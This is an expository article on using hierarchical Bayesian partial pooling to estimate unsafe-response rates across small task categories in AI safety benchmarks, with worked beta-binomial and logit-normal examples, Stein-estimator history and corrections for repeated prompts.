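# Hierarchical Bayesian Pooling of Failure Rates Across Task Categories in AI Safety Evaluations

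## Failure rates by task category and why small categories are unreliable

Hierarchical Bayesian pooling is a statistical method for estimating many related rates together, so that the data on each rate also help to estimate the others. Survey statisticians and epidemiologists developed most of it because they needed figures for places too small to measure well on their own, such as a county with a few hundred residents. AI safety evaluators have a similar problem. They want to know how often a system behaves unsafely on each of many kinds of dangerous request, but some kinds have thousands of trials and others have ten, which is so few that the measured rate is mostly noise.

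### Trials, failures and categories

In *AILuminate*, a benchmark for general-purpose chatbots from the industry consortium MLCommons, each trial consists of a single prompt and the response to it (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). The trial is a failure if the response breaks a written standard, for instance by encouraging suicide or helping someone make a chemical weapon. A panel of language models judges the responses, and people check a small share of the verdicts. Each prompt belongs to one of 12 hazard categories, and the response counts under the prompt's category whatever it contains. If a defamation prompt draws out help with a theft, the failure is recorded as defamation.

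The *failure rate* of a category is the probability that the system behaves unsafely on a randomly drawn trial from that category. Evaluators can't observe it directly, so they estimate it with the *raw rate*, which is failures divided by trials. Survey statisticians call this the direct estimate. Both rates depend on which prompts are in the prompt pool. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models earned "Very Good" or "Good" ratings on AILuminate under standard use, but every tested model did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's defences.

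AILuminate's official test set has 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per hazard. Half imitate a naive user and half imitate someone who knows a few tricks, which leaves 500 of each per hazard. The category "nonviolent crimes" also covers six rather different groups, from drug offences to hacking, and an even split would leave about 83 prompts for each group and type of user. More prompts don't necessarily help, because designers tend to add new divisions along with them. The benchmarks in MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* have 59,624 test prompts in total, but these cover three languages and separate safety and jailbreak tests.

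*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a more extreme case. It takes its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies and arranges them in four layers of 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. Its 5,694 prompts average about 1,424 per category in the top layer, 356 in the second, 127 in the third and only 18 in the fourth. Even 18 overstates the variety, because the team wrote only 1,873 base prompts, about six per fourth-layer category, and produced the rest by rewording them in unusual dialects or adding a claim of expert backing.

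Failure also means something different here. A judge model scores each response 1 for a refusal, 0 for real help and 0.5 for anything ambiguous, and the headline figure is the share of 1s. Calculating a failure rate therefore requires deciding how to count the 0.5s.

Zeng and colleagues' main finding depends on the finest layer. For example, the models they tested refused most hate speech about age, but many were much more likely to produce hate speech about genetic information. That gap isn't visible in the third layer. Fine categories are therefore useful, but it isn't always possible to collect enough data to fill them. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) point out in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, that a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

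### The binomial model and the standard error

The usual model for pass/fail data is the binomial. It assumes that every trial in a category fails with the same probability $p$, and that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next (reworded prompts strain this second assumption). The probability of seeing exactly $y$ failures in $n$ trials is then

$$\Pr(y \mid p, n) = \binom{n}{y} p^{y} (1-p)^{n-y}.$$

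Under this model the raw rate $\hat p = y/n$ is right on average. Any single raw rate can be well off, though, and the *standard error* gives the typical size of the miss:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\hat p (1-\hat p)/n}.$$

Because $n$ is under a square root, an evaluator needs four times as many trials to halve the error.

Six invented categories make this concrete. Suppose a team tests a chatbot on requests for help with online crime and gets these results:

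| Category | Failures / trials | Raw rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: malware | 12 / 200 | 6.0% | 1.7 |
| B: phishing | 7 / 100 | 7.0% | 2.6 |
| C: credential theft | 2 / 10 | 20.0% | 12.6 |
| D: payment fraud | 3 / 150 | 2.0% | 1.1 |
| E: identity fraud | 0 / 50 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| F: fake reviews | 0 / 10 | 0.0% | 0.0 |

Credential theft has by far the highest observed failure rate and fake reviews show no failures, but each result comes from only ten trials. The zeros in the last column are wrong, because ten trials without a failure can't establish that a system never fails.

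### Why the smallest categories come out highest and lowest

The small size of categories C and F helps explain why they are at opposite ends of the table. If all six categories had the same true failure rate of 4.6%, a category with ten trials would have no failures about 62% of the time and a raw rate of 20% or more about 7% of the time. Its raw rate could never be close to 4.6%, because ten trials can only produce rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. A category with 200 trials would have no failures less than 0.01% of the time.

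*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) collects cases in which people overlooked how much rates vary in small groups. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated, and so are the counties with the highest rates. Clean air and fresh food are therefore a poor explanation for the low rates. Going from no cancer deaths to one moves a county of 100 people from one of the lowest rates in the country to one of the highest.

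Schools show the same pattern. Wainer and a colleague looked at fifth-grade reading scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools and found that the smallest 3% of schools made up 12% of the top 50 and 18% of the bottom 50. Advocates of small schools had relied on evidence like the first figure.

How strong is the effect? Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, worked it out for averages of continuous measurements. Let $V$ be the variance of the true values between areas and $W$ the variance of single measurements within an area. The observed average of an area with $n$ measurements then varies around the overall mean with variance

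$$V + W/n,$$

so a small $n$ inflates the spread even though the true values are no more spread out. They used figures from a survey of household radon, with $V = 0.49$ and $W = 1$, and a cut-off meant to pick out the top tenth of counties. By their formula a county with one measured home has about a 20% chance of passing the cut-off, and a county with 261 measured homes has about a 7% chance. Nothing about the counties' true radon levels enters into that difference.

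Small groups may still differ systematically from large ones. In Pennsylvania's eleventh grade, larger schools scored better overall, probably because they can offer more courses and specialised teachers. Small evaluation categories might likewise be more dangerous than large ones, perhaps because the system's developers paid them less attention. But a ranking of raw rates is poor evidence of this, and a team that sends its testers to the worst category and drops the best one is largely responding to differences in sample size.

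### Error bars that are too narrow

One response is to keep the raw rates and add error bars, which matter most when a decision depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a rule that triggers an alarm at a 25% failure rate, and note that few people would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. The standard 95% interval is the raw rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the distribution of the average of independent trials approaches a normal curve as the number of trials grows.

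Confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are unreliable when there are few trials. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested them by simulation, where the true rates are known. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then measured *coverage*, which is how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals had 92.5% coverage, so they missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Coverage was even lower with fewer questions.

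Their simulation is about accuracy, and it probably understates how poorly the normal approximation works for safety failure rates. These rates tend to be close to zero, where the approximation is worst. When a category has no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. With a true rate of 4.6% and ten trials, this happens 62% of the time, so a "95%" interval can cover the true rate at most 38% of the time. In the invented data, the approximation also gives credential theft an interval from −5% to 45%.

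Better intervals are easy to compute. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson score interval, which shifts its centre away from the raw rate, or a simple Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval runs from 6% to 51% for credential theft and from 0% to 28% for fake reviews. These intervals reflect the uncertainty accurately, but they are too wide to be of much use.

### What zero failures can establish

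Zeros deserve a closer look, since a safe system produces a lot of them. An exact upper limit comes straight from the binomial model. The chance of ten clean trials is $(1-p)^{10}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

The one-sided 95% upper limit for fake reviews, with 10 clean trials, is about 26%. A system that failed on a quarter of such requests would still pass ten trials in a row about one time in twenty. Identity fraud, with 50 clean trials, has a limit of 5.8%. Some textbooks and software, like a teaching note from the University of York, use a two-sided version with 0.025 in place of 0.05, which raises the limit for fake reviews to 31%.

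*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) gives a shortcut for the same calculation, known as the "rule of three". If a complication has not occurred in $n$ patients, and $n$ is above 30, the upper limit on its rate is $3/n$. AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", requires a rate of violating responses no higher than 0.1%. A system with no failures on all 1,000 prompts in a hazard category gets the grade, but the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%. Bringing that limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

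### Priors, posteriors and the logit scale

A Bayesian analysis describes what is known about $p$ with a probability distribution. The *prior* is the distribution before seeing the data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of $p$, given here by the binomial formula above. Multiplying the two and rescaling the result gives the *posterior*, the distribution after seeing the data. A 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of the posterior probability, so we can say that $p$ is in this range with probability 95%. A 95% confidence interval supports only the weaker claim that intervals built this way would contain the true value of $p$ in 95% of repetitions.

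For binomial data the convenient prior is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. These act like $a$ imaginary failures and $b$ imaginary successes, and updating is a matter of addition:

$$\text{Beta}(a, b) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a + y,\; b + n - y).$$

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this update to study refusals on 100 harmful prompts, with a separate beta distribution for each prompt. For the prompt about fake reviews, the flat prior Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(1, 11), which has a mean of 8.3% and a 95% credible interval from 0.2% to 28%.

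That mean depends heavily on the prior. Beta(½, ½), another standard prior for expressing no prior knowledge, gives 4.5% from the same ten trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions in this situation, and argue for priors that contain real information. Bowyer and colleagues keep the flat prior because an informative one can be arbitrary and introduce bias. In their own tests, however, the flat prior's intervals were too wide on small datasets when the true rates clustered together.

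Pooling offers a way to resolve this disagreement. A hierarchical model estimates the prior from the chatbot's observed failure rates in the other five categories.

Many such models work with the *logit* of $p$, the natural logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$. A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and a rate of 4.6% has a logit of about −3.0. Rates near zero have very large negative logits, and a raw rate of exactly zero has no finite logit. Because the scale has no floor or ceiling, a model can add and subtract category effects without producing a negative rate. The scale also stretches out the low rates that matter in safety work, so that going from 1% to 2% is a step of 0.70, compared with 0.04 for going from 50% to 51%.

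### Three ways to estimate six rates

The evaluator can keep the six estimates separate and report 20% for credential theft and 0% for fake reviews. This treats the malware and phishing results as irrelevant to credential theft, which is hard to believe when the same safety training affects the model's behavior in all three categories.

The opposite approach is to assume one common rate, $24/520$ or 4.6%, with a standard error of only 0.9 points. That standard error is valid if the categories all have the same failure rate. If they don't, the common rate mainly reflects malware, phishing and payment fraud, which supply 450 of the 520 trials, and it would hide a category whose true failure rate was one in five. AILuminate's reports include both kinds of figure, a grade for each hazard and an overall grade based on all the responses.

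A University of Toronto lecture on groups of very unequal size describes both extremes as bad and hierarchical models as a compromise between them. This compromise, called *partial pooling*, estimates each category's failure rate from its own data and the other categories' data, with weights that depend on how many trials the category has and how much the true rates seem to differ. The estimate for credential theft falls from 20%, the estimate for fake reviews rises from zero, and the estimate for malware, which has 200 trials, hardly changes.

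## How partial pooling stabilises a category's estimate

A hierarchical model for failure rates has two levels. At the lower level, each category has its own true failure rate, and its failures follow the binomial model. At the upper level, the true rates come from a shared distribution, which describes how much they vary across categories. This distribution acts as the prior for every category's rate.

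The basic version treats the categories as *exchangeable*. This means that before seeing any results, the evaluator expects failure rates to differ between categories but has no reason to think that one particular category will have a higher rate than another, or that two particular categories will be especially alike.

### The beta-binomial model

The easiest shared distribution to work with is a beta distribution. We can describe it by its mean $m$ and its prior strength $k$, the number of imaginary trials it is worth. It then contains $km$ imaginary failures and $k(1-m)$ imaginary successes. A category with $y$ failures in $n$ real trials has the posterior mean

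$$\frac{y + km}{n + k} \;=\; \frac{n}{n+k}\cdot\frac{y}{n} \;+\; \frac{k}{n+k}\cdot m.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the raw rate and the prior mean. The raw rate has a weight of $n/(n+k)$, so the estimate for a category with $k$ trials is halfway between the two.

For the invented data on online crime, we set $m = 5\%$ and $k = 40$. This prior is equivalent to two failures in 40 trials, and it implies that true failure rates vary between categories with a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. For credential theft, we add the two imaginary failures to the two observed ones and the 40 imaginary trials to the ten observed ones, which gives an estimate of 4/50, or 8%.

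| Category | Failures / trials | Raw rate | Weight on own data | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: malware | 12 / 200 | 6.0% | 83% | 5.8% |
| B: phishing | 7 / 100 | 7.0% | 71% | 6.4% |
| C: credential theft | 2 / 10 | 20.0% | 20% | 8.0% |
| D: payment fraud | 3 / 150 | 2.0% | 79% | 2.6% |
| E: identity fraud | 0 / 50 | 0.0% | 56% | 2.2% |
| F: fake reviews | 0 / 10 | 0.0% | 20% | 4.0% |

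The estimates for the four larger categories move by at most 2.2 points, while the estimate for credential theft drops by 12. Identity fraud and fake reviews both had no failures, but their estimates now differ because 50 trials without a failure are much better evidence of a low failure rate than ten.

### How much of the precision comes from the prior

Pooling also narrows the intervals. The posterior for credential theft is Beta(4, 46), which has a 95% credible interval from 2.3% to 17%. The Wilson interval, which uses only the category's own ten trials, runs from 6% to 51%.

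Fake reviews are a more troubling case. The team ran ten trials without a failure, which on their own give a 95% upper limit of about 26% on the failure rate. With the shared prior, the posterior is Beta(2, 48) and the limit falls to about 9%. Without a prior, the team would need 31 trials without a failure to get the limit that low.

The extra information comes entirely from the prior. Before the team tested any requests for fake reviews, the prior already gave an upper limit of 11.6%, and the ten trials lowered it by only about two points. The 9% figure therefore rests mostly on results from the other categories and the assumption that fake reviews resemble them. If that assumption is wrong, ten trials without a failure are very unlikely to reveal it.

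Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, use the beta-binomial model to compare the accuracy of AI systems across tasks. In a simulated example, systems A and B each answer half the questions correctly on one task with 10,000 questions and another with 20,000. On a third task, with only 200 questions, A gets 100 right and B gets 115. B really is slightly better. A standard resampling interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero, but the hierarchical model's interval excludes zero and favours B.

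The model reached the right answer largely because the prior already contained it, so this result is weaker evidence for pooling than it seems. The prior for each system carried as much weight as about 4,000 imaginary questions per task, and it was centred on 50% accuracy for A and 52.5% for B. On the 10,000-question task, the two systems had identical results, but the prior alone moves the estimate for B to 50.7% and leaves A at 50.0%.

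### The logit-normal model

The second common form puts the shared distribution on the logit scale:

$$\text{logit}(p_i) = \mu + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $p_i$ is the true failure rate in category $i$, $\mu$ is the average logit, and $u_i$ is the category's effect, meaning the difference between its logit and the average. The between-category spread $\sigma$ controls the amount of pooling, as $k$ does in the beta-binomial model, but in the opposite direction. A large $\sigma$ means that categories differ a lot, so each category's estimate should rely mainly on its own data.

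A normal approximation makes the weights explicit. Let $x_i$ be the logit of the raw rate. With enough trials, $x_i$ is roughly normal around the true logit, with a sampling variance of about

$$s_i^2 = \frac{1}{n_i\, p_i (1-p_i)}.$$

There are now two sources of information about the category, $x_i$ with variance $s_i^2$ and the average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The best way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which gives

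$$w_i x_i + (1 - w_i)\mu, \qquad w_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s_i^2}.$$

If the categories hardly differ, $\sigma$ is close to zero and every estimate is close to the average. If they differ widely, or if a category has many trials, $w_i$ is close to one and the category's estimate stays near its raw rate.

The two models give the same weights when $k = 1/(\sigma^2 p(1-p))$. For a failure rate of 5%, a prior strength of 40 corresponds to $\sigma \approx 0.73$. About two-thirds of categories would then have true rates between 2.5% and 10%.

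With these numbers, malware has a sampling variance of 0.089 and an own-data weight of 86%, and its estimate is still 5.8%. The approximation is poor for credential theft. The formula for the sampling variance uses the raw rate of 20%, which gives a weight of 46% and an estimate of 9.7%. If we use 5% instead, the weight falls to 20% and the estimate to 6.7%. The calculation fails for identity fraud and fake reviews because their raw rates are zero, and zero has no finite logit.

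In practice, evaluators avoid the approximation by keeping the binomial model for the failures and using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method that draws thousands of plausible combinations of all the unknown quantities. This takes more computing than adding imaginary trials, but the logit-normal form is easy to extend, because anything else that affects the failure rate can be added to the sum alongside $u_i$.

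### Estimating the prior from the data

So far $m$ and $k$ have been given. A hierarchical model learns them from the results of all the categories together. For any $m$ and $k$, we can calculate how probable the observed failures in a category were by averaging the binomial probability over the beta prior:

$$\Pr(y \mid n, m, k) = \binom{n}{y}\frac{B\big(km + y,\; k(1-m) + n - y\big)}{B\big(km,\; k(1-m)\big)},$$

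where $B$ is the beta function, which has standard routines in any statistics package. Multiplying these probabilities across categories gives a likelihood for $m$ and $k$. If the raw rates vary about as much as chance alone would produce, the likelihood favours a large $k$ and heavy pooling. If they vary much more than that, it favours a small one.

*Empirical Bayes* picks the values of $m$ and $k$ with the highest likelihood and treats them as known. *Full Bayes* gives $m$ and $k$ priors and averages the results over their plausible values.

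For the six invented categories, with $m$ held at 5%, the likelihood is highest when $k$ is about 65, but it is 96% as high at $k = 40$ and 72% as high at $k = 20$. It is 57% as high when $k$ is infinite, which would mean that all six categories have the same failure rate. The data barely constrain $k$, yet the estimate for credential theft is 10% with $k = 20$, 7% with $k = 65$ and 5% with infinite $k$. An empirical Bayes analysis would report 7% with an interval that is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in $k$. A full Bayes interval includes that uncertainty, although with so few categories the result also depends on the prior for $k$ or $\sigma$.

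More trials in the existing categories help only up to a point. Even if the team knew all six true failure rates exactly, it would have only six examples for estimating how much failure rates vary across categories. With hundreds of categories, the choice between empirical and full Bayes matters much less.

The shape of the shared distribution is also an assumption. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al.) uses empirical Bayes to estimate how often language models solve a coding task at least once in several attempts. Adding a point mass at zero was particularly useful on some data where many tasks had success rates at or near zero. A well-defended chatbot could easily produce the same pattern, with almost no failures in most categories and a substantial failure rate in a few, and a single smooth curve would fit those rates badly.

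### From Stein to small-area estimation

These methods grew out of a result that many statisticians found hard to believe. In 1956 Charles Stein showed that when you estimate several averages at once from independent normal measurements, some method has a lower expected total squared error than the obvious one of reporting each observed average, whatever the true values are. In 1961 Willard James and Stein published a simple formula that achieves this by pulling every observed value towards a common point.

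Suppose there are $N$ observed values $x_i$, scaled so that each has a sampling variance of 1, and let $\bar{x}$ be their average. The version of the formula that pulls towards $\bar{x}$ is

$$\bar{x} + \left(1 - \frac{N-3}{S}\right)(x_i - \bar{x}), \qquad S = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

The bracket containing $S$ is an own-data weight estimated from the data. If the true values were all equal, chance alone would make $S$ about $N-1$, and the weight would usually be small. Differences between the true values make $S$ larger and move the weight towards one. Estimating the weight from the data in this way is empirical Bayes, although James and Stein didn't derive their estimator that way.

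Few people used the formula at first. The statistician John Tukey said in 1972 that it wouldn't save more than ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, set out to show otherwise with baseball data. They took 18 major league players who had each batted exactly 45 times early in the 1970 season and tried to predict each player's batting average for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected an extreme case to be hard for the method. They transformed the averages so that all had roughly equal sampling variance, as the formula requires.

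$S$ came to about 19, when chance alone would give 17, so each player's own record got a weight of only 21%. Pooling reduced the total squared prediction error on the transformed scale from 17.56 to 5.01, and its prediction was closer than the raw average for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was narrowly one of the three exceptions. He had hit .400, the formula predicted .290, and he went on to hit .346.

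Efron and Morris also extended the method to groups of unequal size, using blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, on 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. In the city with the highest raw figure, infections were 29% above the number expected for its age distribution, with a standard error of 30 points. Pooling reduced that estimate to 3.5%. The city with the second-highest figure was 21% above expectation with a standard error of 4 points, and pooling reduced its estimate only to 19%.

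Fay and Herriot made the method part of official statistics in 1979. They needed income figures for places with fewer than 1,000 people, where the samples from the 1970 US census were very small. They pulled each place's estimate towards a prediction from a regression, rather than towards the same average for every place. Their estimates had a smaller average error than either the raw sample figures or the averages for the surrounding counties, and the Census Bureau adopted them for a programme that shared federal revenue with local governments. In their model, the weight on a place's own data has the same form, $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \text{sampling variance})$, but $\sigma$ now measures how far the true values lie from the regression's predictions.

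A recent test on an AI benchmark suggests that the regression can matter more than the pooling. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated the accuracy of the language model phi-4 on 34 types of task from repeated 10% samples, or about 27 questions per type. They had its results on all 9,324 questions, so they could compare each estimate with the true accuracy. The raw rates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Pooling towards a common average reduced this to 8.0, while pooling towards a regression prediction based on how many earlier models had answered the questions correctly reduced it to 6.8.

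A likely reason is that accuracy varies a great deal between tasks such as following formatting instructions and solving hard mathematics problems, so the common average is a poor predictor of accuracy on any one type. Failure rates may or may not be more alike across hazard categories, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the baseball result carries over.

### Why total error falls when some estimates get worse

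Stigler (1990) complains that the usual proofs of Stein's result convince people that it's true without showing them why, and offers an explanation based on Francis Galton's work on regression towards the mean. On a graph with each category's raw rate on the horizontal axis and its true rate on the vertical axis, reporting the raw rates amounts to predicting the true rates with a line of slope one. But sampling error makes the raw rates more spread out than the true rates, so the line that best predicts the true rates is flatter. With equal sampling variances, its slope is the variance of the true rates divided by the variance of the raw rates, and this ratio is the own-data weight.

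The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* illustrates how much partial pooling can reduce error. For 20 quantities whose true values vary as much as the sampling error does, reporting the observed values gives an expected total squared error of 20. Someone who knew the shared distribution exactly could reduce this to 10, and the James–Stein formula, which has to estimate the distribution, reduces it to 11.5.

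But the guarantee covers only the total. For a single category, pooling reduces the random error and adds a systematic one. Consider a category with ten trials and a true failure rate of $p$, using the same prior as before. The expected squared error of the raw rate is $p(1-p)/10$. The pooled estimate puts a weight of 0.2 on the category's own data, so its expected squared error is

$$0.2^2 \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{10} + 0.8^2\,(p - 0.05)^2.$$

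The first term is the random error, which pooling makes 25 times smaller. The second is the bias from pulling the estimate towards 5%. If the true rate is 5%, there is no bias, and the typical error falls from 6.9 percentage points to 1.4, but if the true rate is 30%, the typical error rises from 14 points to 20. Pooling helps as long as the true rate is between about 1% and 21%. If the prior is accurate, only about 6% of categories fall outside that range, which is why pooling reduces the total error.

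Pooling tends to worsen the estimates for categories whose true rates are extreme. The same chapter describes 1,000 simulated seasons for 18 baseball players, with true averages based on the 1970 records and 90 turns at bat per player. The James–Stein formula reduced the total squared error by about 39%, but it did worse than the raw average for four players, the two best and the two worst. It underestimated the player based on Clemente in all 1,000 simulations. As the chapter points out, any baseball fan would have known that Clemente didn't belong in a pool with 17 ordinary hitters. Exchangeability was therefore the wrong assumption for someone with that knowledge.

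Efron and Morris calculated that in a group of 18, pooling could raise one member's expected squared error to as much as 4.6 times that of its raw average. They therefore limited how far the formula can move any single estimate. One version of this limit lowered the worst case to about 1.5 times and kept 80% of the overall reduction in error.

Total squared error may also be the wrong thing for a safety evaluator to minimise. It penalises an overestimate of five points as much as an underestimate of five points, and enough small gains in other categories can offset a large miss in the most dangerous one. A team that wants an accurate overall profile of a system should usually pool, but there is less reason to trust pooling when the main aim is to avoid missing one very bad category, because the method performs worst for extreme cases.

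### A safety study that pooled across tasks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compares pooled and separate models directly. It reports a randomised trial of whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory work relevant to making a virus. The unsafe outcome here is a person succeeding at a task with a chatbot's help. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, using harmless materials. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

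The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Only nine people did, four with language models and five without. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data were consistent with the models helping a lot or hindering a lot. The results for single tasks were also imprecise. The ratio was 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) for cell culture, where many people succeeded, and 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) for measuring RNA, where few did.

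The team then fitted four Bayesian models, an analysis it hadn't planned in advance. Two estimated the success rate and the effect of language models separately for each task, and the other two partially pooled these estimates across tasks. In each pair, one model used only the task results, and the other also allowed for differences in skill between participants, since the same people attempted all five tasks.

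The team used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose between the models. This method estimates how well a model would predict each result if it were fitted to all the others, then adds up the logarithms of the predicted probabilities to give a score. Scores closer to zero are better. The calculation also gives an effective number of parameters, which measures how freely the model can adapt to the data.

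| Model | Cross-validation score | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, separate | −364.9 | 10.0 |
| Tasks only, pooled | −362.7 | 7.2 |
| With participant skill, separate | −310.8 | 97.9 |
| With participant skill, pooled | −309.0 | 94.4 |

In the first model, each of the five tasks has a baseline and an effect, which makes ten parameters. Partial pooling loosely constrains them, so the effective number of parameters is about seven.

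Hong and colleagues chose the pooled model with participant skill, which had the best score. Allowing for participant skill improved the score by more than 50 points, which is strong evidence that people differ in skill. Pooling improved it by only about two points, and each score has a standard error of about 16, so the evidence that pooling improves prediction is weak. Weak evidence is about what one would expect with five tasks, and it is a reason to justify pooling by whether the tasks are plausibly similar, not by the score alone.

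With the chosen model, the estimated ratio for the core tasks was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that language models helped. The estimate moved from a slight hindrance to a modest benefit, and the interval became much narrower. This is probably mainly because the models use everyone's results on the individual tasks, while the original ratio depended on the nine people who finished all three. Shrinkage probably mattered less, since the overall ratios were broadly similar in all four models, including the separate ones. The choice of model made more difference to the estimates for individual tasks, which is where shrinkage acts.

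The pooled model can also predict the effect on a new task, which separate estimates can't do. Hong and colleagues drew a new task from the shared distribution and estimated that language models would multiply a beginner's chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They take the upper end as evidence against average effects larger than about 2.6 times. This prediction depends on exchangeability even more than the other estimates do, because there are no data on the new task. If language models are much more useful for some step that the trial left out, such as obtaining the materials, the interval doesn't apply to that step.

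## Repeated prompts, similar prompts and grading errors

The beta-binomial weight on a category's own data, $n/(n+k)$, assumes that the $n$ trials are independent. Evaluators often break this assumption by running each prompt many times or writing several versions of it. These extra trials carry less information about the category than new, unrelated prompts would. Treating them as independent shrinks the estimate too little and makes its interval too narrow.

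### How repeated runs inflate the trial count

Suppose an evaluator writes $J$ prompts for a category with failure rate $p$ and runs each one $m$ times. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. It is 0 if all the prompts are equally likely to fail, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does.

Each run has variance $p(1-p)$, and two runs of the same prompt have covariance $\rho\,p(1-p)$. The number of failures in $m$ runs of one prompt therefore has variance

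$$m\,p(1-p) + m(m-1)\rho\,p(1-p) = m\,p(1-p)\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

Independent runs would give only $m\,p(1-p)$. The extra factor, $1+(m-1)\rho$, is called the *design effect*. Dividing the trial count by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Jm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 10 prompts, 20 runs each and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 10.5, so the 200 trials carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. If $k = 40$, the weight on the category's own data should be 32% instead of 83%. For a category with a raw rate of 20% and a prior mean of 5%, this lowers the pooled estimate from 17.5% to 9.8%. Extra runs per prompt hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed $J/\rho = 20$. With 100 runs per prompt, it is only 19.8.

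The error is worse when the model also has to estimate $k$. Suppose many categories all have a failure rate of 5% and the same mix of safe and dangerous prompts, and each is tested with 10 prompts and 20 runs per prompt, as before. Their raw rates will have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, because each depends on only ten prompts. If the 200 runs were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so a model that assumes independence treats the rest as real differences between categories. It would estimate $k$ at about 20 and give each category's own data a weight of 91%, when the right weight is zero.

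### How closely repeated runs agree

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models five attempts at each of 99 programming problems. The correlation between attempts ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

Treating every attempt as an independent trial gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for estimating performance on new problems. They were about twice as wide as necessary for estimating average performance on those 99 problems, because differences in difficulty cause no sampling error when the problems are fixed. A category's failure rate usually has to cover prompts outside the test set, so the comparison for new problems is the relevant one. These correlations might be lower elsewhere, because Zhou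 and colleagues used a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random.

Safety tests show some evidence of the same pattern. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on five prompts from each third-layer category of AIR-Bench. With three runs per prompt at temperature zero, the worst model failed about 32% of the time. About two-thirds of the prompts produced no failures in three runs. That is close to the 68% we would expect if each prompt always gave the same result, compared with about 32% if the runs had been independent.

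Broadwater then ran each prompt up to 100 times and treated every run as an independent trial. This gives up to 500 trials per category, but if $\rho$ is 0.5, five prompts with 100 runs each provide only about as much information about the category's failure rate as ten independent trials. The extra runs did expose intermittent failures that three runs had missed, so they are good evidence about those particular prompts but much weaker evidence about the categories.

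### Adding a prompt-level effect

The usual remedy is to give each prompt its own effect in the logit-normal model. For prompt $j$ in category $i$,

$$\text{logit}(p_{ij}) = \mu + u_i + v_{ij}, \qquad v_{ij} \sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau^2),$$

where $\tau$ measures how much prompts differ within a category. The failures of each prompt follow a binomial distribution with its own probability $p_{ij}$. If repeated runs mostly agree, the model estimates a large $\tau$ and gives little extra weight to a category for having many runs. The allowance for participant skill in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues worked the same way.

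Ten prompts provide little information about $\tau$, so it makes sense to estimate one value from all the categories together. If every prompt is run only once, the data can't separate $v_{ij}$ from ordinary chance, but then repeated runs don't inflate the count, so it needs no correction.

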